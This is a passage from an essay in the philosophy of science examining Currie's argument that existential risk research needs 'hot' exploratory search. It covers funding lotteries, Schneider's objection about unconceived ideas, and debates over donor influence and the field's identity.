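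Harnagel (2018), in *A mid-level approach to modeling scientific communities*, tried to make such a model more realistic by adding publication data and findings from studies of peer review. On a changing landscape, both pure and modified lotteries performed about as well as a funder with perfect selection. The added evidence makes this result more useful for policy, though it still comes from a simulation.

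Some funding schemes that aim to encourage novel ideas already select projects partly by lottery. Avin (2018), in *Mavericks and Lotteries*, lists the Explorer Grants of New Zealand's Health Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" programme and another New Zealand scheme for seed projects. These schemes are a practical place to begin the trials Currie asks for.

More exploration is not always better, however. Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor argued in 2023 that the mechanisms that keep a scientific community diverse can also make it take too long to agree on a theory that works. Such a delay could do harm in a field that has to advise on urgent dangers. The models best support Currie's first premise where peer reviewers decide who gets money. They give much less support to the idea that competition or the desire for credit alone makes science conservative.

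### Schneider's objection: ideas that nobody has had

Even if academic incentives discourage hot search, it does not follow that a field needs it. Schneider, prompted by the physicist Carlo Rovelli, questions this second step.

Rovelli complained in 2018 that too much theoretical physics had become guesswork, with physicists proposing theories that had little in their favour except that nobody had ruled them out. He thinks this rarely works, because there are too many possibilities and people are less imaginative than they suppose. Speculation that feels wild is often a rearrangement of familiar ideas. In his view, the great advances came from new data or from working very closely with existing theories.

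On Currie's definition, physicists who guess in this way could count as highly creative, since they try ideas far from what anyone has reason to expect. If Rovelli is right, their field is in poor health all the same. Schneider's explanation turns on the way Currie measures distance:

1. Currie measures how distant an idea is by the researcher's priors. A hot search gives more attention to ideas with low priors.
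2. An idea that nobody has conceived does not have a low prior. It has a prior of zero.
3. A hotter search redistributes attention among ideas that already have some prior, so no amount of heat will reach the unconceived one.
4. Where progress depends on revolutionary ideas, a community can therefore score highly for creativity and still lack what it needs.

A small calculation, which is not Schneider's, shows why step 3 holds. Suppose a researcher gives three ideas priors of 90%, 9% and 1%, and no one has thought of a fourth, so it gets 0%. A cold searcher might divide her time in proportion to these priors. One standard way to heat up the search is to take the square root of each prior and rescale the results to add up to 100%, which changes the shares to about 70%, 22% and 7%. Higher roots add more heat and bring all three shares closer to a third. The fourth idea's share stays at zero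 because any root of zero is zero.

The objection is awkward for Currie because he adapts Stanford's account of why, in Stanford's view, modern science fails to discover "unconceived alternatives". A reform that encouraged scientists to try improbable ideas might do nothing to help them conceive new ones.

Cold search can also produce new ideas. O'Connor mentions Alexander Fleming, who was doing routine bacteriology in 1928 when mould contaminated some of his dishes and led him to penicillin. He made no bold jump, but one lucky accident is weak evidence of how often routine work leads to such discoveries.

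Currie accepts that cold search may suit most of science, so the case of physics alone does not refute him. Schneider concedes that existential risk may be an exception to his objection but thinks such exceptions are hard to identify. To know that a field needs only a wider search among existing ideas, one would have to know that they include the important ones.

Currie's emphasis on dangers that nobody has thought of makes this harder. Strategists in 1950, for example, had not thought of nuclear winter, so they had never judged it improbable. Scientists first worked out in the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests. A hotter search in 1950 would have given more attention to dangers on the fringe of discussion, but nobody was discussing nuclear winter yet, even on the fringe.

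Hot search is still useful for dangers that are known but neglected because they seem too odd or disreputable to study. Price's worry about "flakey" subjects concerns this kind of neglect. These dangers have low priors rather than none, so Schneider's objection doesn't apply to this part of Currie's case.

### How Currie could reply

Currie could answer that researchers search as a group, and a group with varied backgrounds has fewer blind spots than any of its members. An idea that has never occurred to a physicist may be familiar to an epidemiologist. His definition of a creative community already allows for this. The reply reduces the problem, but the group still can't consider an idea that has occurred to none of its members.

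Currie could also deny that people must know of an idea before they search for it. In the landscape models, scientists walk onto squares without knowing what they will find there. Real researchers may also try one unlikely idea and discover another on the way, as Currie says palaeontologists do when they speculate. This is probably his best answer to step 3, because the calculation above assumes a fixed list of ideas, and research can add to that list. But he would then need evidence that attempts far from existing research add more ideas than careful work close to it, and Rovelli doubts that they do.

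Another reply would use Currie's call for systematic ways of finding possible sources of risk. Researchers could start from what people need to survive and ask what might destroy each of those things. This could lead them to an unfamiliar danger through its effects, before they had thought of its cause. For example, someone who asked in 1950 what could stop harvests around the world might have listed a loss of sunlight, and then looked for anything that could cause it.

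This seems the most promising reply for existential risk, but it changes the argument. Working through a list of vital systems is methodical, and Currie associates methodical work with cold search. The community would explore a wide space, as he wants, but the method would matter more than anyone's willingness to jump. Funders who accepted this would look for good search procedures as well as mavericks.

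### Productive and idle speculation

Rovelli's complaint raises another problem for Currie. Even when speculation produces new ideas, most of them may be worthless, and Currie admits that his definition does not clearly separate creative search from chaotic search. In "Science and Speculation" (2021), he returns to the subject and argues against judging a speculation only by how little evidence supports it. He proposes asking what the speculation is meant to do, and whether that is useful given the obstacles and resources in the field.

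In existential risk research, this would favour a scenario that helps researchers decide what to measure or which safeguard to test. A frightening story would count for little, however original, if it didn't change what anyone did next. In a related account of scientific novelty, Sánchez-Dorado (2020) holds that creative models and methods are valuable when they can clarify a tradition, prove fruitful or serve exploratory aims.

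Currie's later paper with Derek Turner, "Creativity Without Agency" (2023), is less help here. Currie and Turner argue that a process such as evolution can be creative without anyone directing it, and they judge creativity by whether the products deserve a certain kind of aesthetic appreciation. A funder deciding between two speculative proposals does not yet have any products to judge.

The account in "Science and Speculation" is more useful to funders, but it departs from the 2019 definition. Distance from a researcher's priors no longer makes a speculation worth pursuing, and a modest guess that leads to a test may be better than a remote one that doesn't. Currie can still claim that existential risk research needs to explore widely, but he has a weaker case for judging how well it explores by the temperature of the search.

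## Academic discipline or funder-shaped movement: what Currie's view implies

People who study existential risk disagree about what kind of field they work in. Some see it as a new academic discipline with a practical aim, while others see it as something closer to a movement, whose early members and wealthy donors settled its values before most of today's researchers arrived. Currie has defended a third view, that the field may not need clear borders. His 2019 paper is about incentives rather than this dispute, but it has consequences for all three positions.

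### A new field in three waves

Currie calls existential risk research an "emerging discipline" and hopes that describing it early will help people decide how to shape it. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, go further and announce "the establishment of an entirely new field of study". They use Currie's chapter to argue that the field should examine its own habits, since researchers can't assume the norms they are creating will make it creative enough. They also credit the paper with a profound effect on the research culture of the Cambridge centre, although their examples are exploratory research methods rather than changes in how researchers are rewarded.

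The anthology opens with a history by SJ Beard and Émile Torres, who divide the field's development up to 2020 into three waves. The first began in the early 2000s with a small group of transhumanists, who hoped technology would let people outgrow human limits. Members such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the technologies needed for this future might destroy humanity first. To them, anything that permanently kept humanity from reaching that future was an existential catastrophe.

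The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. Its members compare causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. Many reasoned that most people who will ever live may live in the future, so preventing extinction could matter more than almost anything else. They brought money and researchers to existing institutes and helped found new ones. Beard and Torres estimated that a large portion of the field's scholars, perhaps a significant majority, were effective altruists who gave great weight to the long-term future.

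In the third wave, which began in the late 2010s, researchers joined from disaster studies, the earth sciences and public policy. Many did not share these ethical views. They studied what makes societies vulnerable as well as the hazards they face. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and policy researcher, argued that researchers in the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden and technological, to slow ones such as soil erosion and water shortages. Beard and Torres place Currie's loose definition of existential risk in this wave.

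On this account, the field started with a narrow set of values and has become broader as it has grown. Beard and Torres belong to the third wave, so they are not neutral about this change. They warn that the waves are not separate groups of people, because many scholars have moved between them.

### Whose values and whose money?

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of the Cambridge centre, doubt that the field has changed so much. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" still dominates it. This approach combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being, and strong longtermism, which holds that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future.

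Cremer and Kemp point out that few people hold this combination of beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. Many people would also reject what the combination implies. If failing to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe, then a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress falls into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

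Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular belief may be true, but they object to building one group's values into the definition of the subject, because the definition affects which dangers researchers study and which policies they recommend to everyone else. They would separate research on how humanity might die out from the ethics of extinction. They also want researchers with more varied views, and more public deliberation about policy. In the anthology reprint, Cremer and Kemp (2024) warn that without such changes the field could recommend responses that do more harm than good.

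They also trace the field's funding, using figures from December 2021. Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given over $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million to work on risks from AI, some of it unrelated to existential risk. It had given over $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute. The technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Cambridge centre, and Elon Musk had given $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute. These figures are incomplete and now five years old. They show that a few donors paid for much of the field, but not that the donors influenced its conclusions.

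Cremer gave some evidence of influence in a forum post published alongside the paper, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She wrote that some people had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars had told her and Kemp privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them grants. She added that she and Kemp did not know whether these fears were justified.

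Several people involved in funding replied under the post. One promised that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions in his decisions. The head of EA Funds, another grant-maker, said the organization was interested in funding critiques. One commenter called the paper poorly argued and said funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that could do harm. Others thought this would give funders far too much power.

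All this is testimony, and it doesn't establish that anyone lost a grant. But the fears could matter even if they were mistaken. People who expect a funder to dislike criticism may keep it to themselves, so a funder who welcomes criticism could still receive very little of it.

### Building a community outside the university

AI safety, the part of the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, has gone furthest in developing its own institutions. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's "baggage" but may have deprived them of some of its strengths.

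Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described this ecosystem in 2024, examining its online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions. They concluded that these activities hold together a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, whose members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

Some of this looks promising by Currie's standard. A researcher can post on a forum without a journal's approval, and Stanford recommends prizes as one alternative to ordinary grants. But Ahmed and colleagues also imagine a computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and then takes a job at an AI company. If many people enter the field this way, they will probably start with similar expectations. As a group, even bold researchers may then explore a narrower range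 of ideas than cautious researchers with different backgrounds.

Whether this has happened is an open question. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community keeps going, but they do not compare the range of its ideas with that of a university field. They deliberately leave out most discussion of parallel communities, such as AI ethics.

### A field without strict borders

Currie took a more relaxed view of the field's identity in 2018, when he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge centre introduced his special issue of *Futures* with *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*. They list some outward signs of a discipline: the Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, at least six similar bodies followed by 2016, and four universities, including Copenhagen and Harvard, had begun to offer courses or workshops that covered existential risk.

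Even so, they think it may be difficult to set strict limits on the field, because some dangers remain undiscovered and because dealing with both known and unknown dangers takes policy and governance at several levels and over different timescales. They suggest that existential risk can also serve as a framework, a set of questions that people in other fields apply to their own subjects. John Halstead, a contributor to the issue, did this with geoengineering. He asked whether research on it would raise or lower the risk to humanity's survival, not only whether it would cool the planet.

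This suits Currie's argument about creativity. A climate scientist who borrows the framework keeps the methods and expectations of her own discipline, which differ from those of someone trained at an existential risk institute. But she also keeps her discipline's incentives. If her department rewards only work on its core subjects, she may never ask about human survival. A dedicated centre can pay people to ask such questions full time, so the framework is more useful as an addition to the field than as a replacement for it.

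### What the publication record shows

The best quantitative evidence comes from Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of academic work, and found 3,437 documents that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They grouped documents that cited many of the same sources. Removing unconnected and irrelevant material left 1,105 documents for review, in ten clusters. Kemp co-wrote the paper, and everyone who sorted the clusters had worked on the subject before.

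The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Much of the early work was on foundational and governance topics, but later research spread more evenly across subjects including pandemics, food security and biotechnology. AI is the largest topic, followed closely by climate change. The wider spread of topics fits Beard and Torres's account of a field becoming more varied.

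The researchers are less varied. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications, and about 75% of authors are men, judging by first names. None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman. A small group writes most of the documents in the foundations and food security clusters. Many of the most prolific authors come from four organisations, one of which, the Future of Humanity Institute, has since closed.

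Some evidence also supports the framework view. Researchers in many other fields discuss existential risk without making it their main subject, and no journal covers the whole area. But defining the field's borders by search terms can mislead. Scholars have studied the dangers of nuclear war for decades, yet the topic does not form its own cluster, perhaps because many of them never use the two search terms.

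These numbers do not fully support any of the three positions. Topics have multiplied while authorship has stayed concentrated, which could happen in a young discipline or a growing movement. The review also does not track who funded each document or what its authors believed, so it cannot show whether donors narrowed the field. A larger number of topics does not guarantee creativity in Currie's sense either, because researchers could approach ten subjects with the same few ideas.

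### What Currie's standard implies

Currie does not apply his idea of well-adapted science to this dispute, but the idea has some implications for it. The first is that a practical goal does not make a field less scientific, since crisis disciplines such as conservation biology also have one. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a definition of AI safety based on its practical goal, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find that researchers and organisations often talk about the field in ways that conflict with this definition. A shared goal can therefore formally define a field while its members use a different idea of who belongs.

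On Currie's view, academic respectability could also make matters worse. Jehn and colleagues recommend new conferences and possibly new journals, which would give scattered researchers a place to meet and publish. However, Currie lists disciplinary focus, uniform publishing standards and institutionalised teaching among the causes of conservatism. The editors of a flagship journal could soon decide which questions count as serious, and students would learn to ask them. But a community needs some record of what its members have tried, and a good journal could provide one. By Currie's standard, a journal would be worth having if it published careful studies that failed and work from unfamiliar disciplines, but might not be if it copied established journals.

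A private donor can quickly fund an idea that academic reviewers would reject. But Currie also lists centralised funding as a cause of conservatism, and he does not exempt private funders. If most of a field depends on two or three foundations, their staff may have as much power over its choice of topics as any government panel.

Dependence on a few donors also makes a field fragile. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. His exchange went bankrupt that year and the fund dissolved. A researcher who had planned several years of speculative work around one of its grants would have had good reason to choose safer work next time.

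The number and variety of funders therefore seem to matter more than whether they are public or private. This fits Stanford's history, in which early patrons left science fairly free partly because they wanted different things. It also gives Currie a reason to support some of Cremer's proposals, such as breaking up large funding bodies, paying for critical work and letting more people decide how to distribute grants. But more funders would help only if they had different tastes, since ten foundations that took advice from the same few people would in effect be centralised.

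Grants from the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported Currie's 2019 paper, Beard and Torres's history, and the conference behind the *Futures* issue. Each publication carries a statement that its opinions are not necessarily the foundation's. The grants are no reason to dismiss the arguments. They show that private money can pay for criticism of how research is organised, although these authors were not criticising Templeton.

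### Who decides which results are wanted?

Currie and the democratisers ask partly different questions. Currie asks whether incentives produce the results people want from a field, while Cremer and Kemp ask who decides which results those are.

A foundation might want humanity to settle other planets and reward any promising idea for getting there safely. Its researchers might search widely, and the field would be well adapted to the foundation's goal. Cremer and Kemp would still object that most people had no say in choosing that goal. In another case, a citizens' assembly might make food supplies after a global disaster the priority, but a cautious panel might then fund only familiar proposals. The goal would have democratic support, but the incentives would still be bad.

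Better incentives therefore cannot resolve Cremer and Kemp's criticism, and Currie's would remain even if the field chose its goals more fairly. People who disagree about goals will also disagree about what counts as success. Someone who accepts the techno-utopian definition will want research that protects technological progress, whereas Kuhlemann would want much more research on slow damage to soil and water. Rewards that suit one of these aims could be wrong for the other.

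Currie does care about who takes part. He writes that the benefits of dangerous technologies should not go mainly to a privileged elite, and that excluding minority groups and people from the global south probably makes science less productive as well as less just. People with different lives may notice different dangers, so by his own standard he has reason to want a wider range of people in the field. Beard and Hobson connect the two concerns by suggesting two questions to ask of any method: how it balances exploring new ideas against exploiting familiar ones, and "who gets to decide".

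Public involvement can also hinder research. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh support democratic reflection on new technologies, but in his paper on geoengineering, Currie uses the cancelled SPICE balloon to argue that people should also judge rules by their effect on scientists' incentives. If scientists expect consultation to delay speculative work for years, they may choose safer subjects.

Cremer and Kemp could reply that they mainly want the public to judge the field's policy recommendations, not to approve every idea before anyone explores it. Researchers could then speculate freely, and consultation would begin when someone proposed to act on the results. That would work well for philosophy or computer modelling, but it would be harder to apply to outdoor climate experiments or research on dangerous pathogens, where the work itself might affect people who had no say in it.
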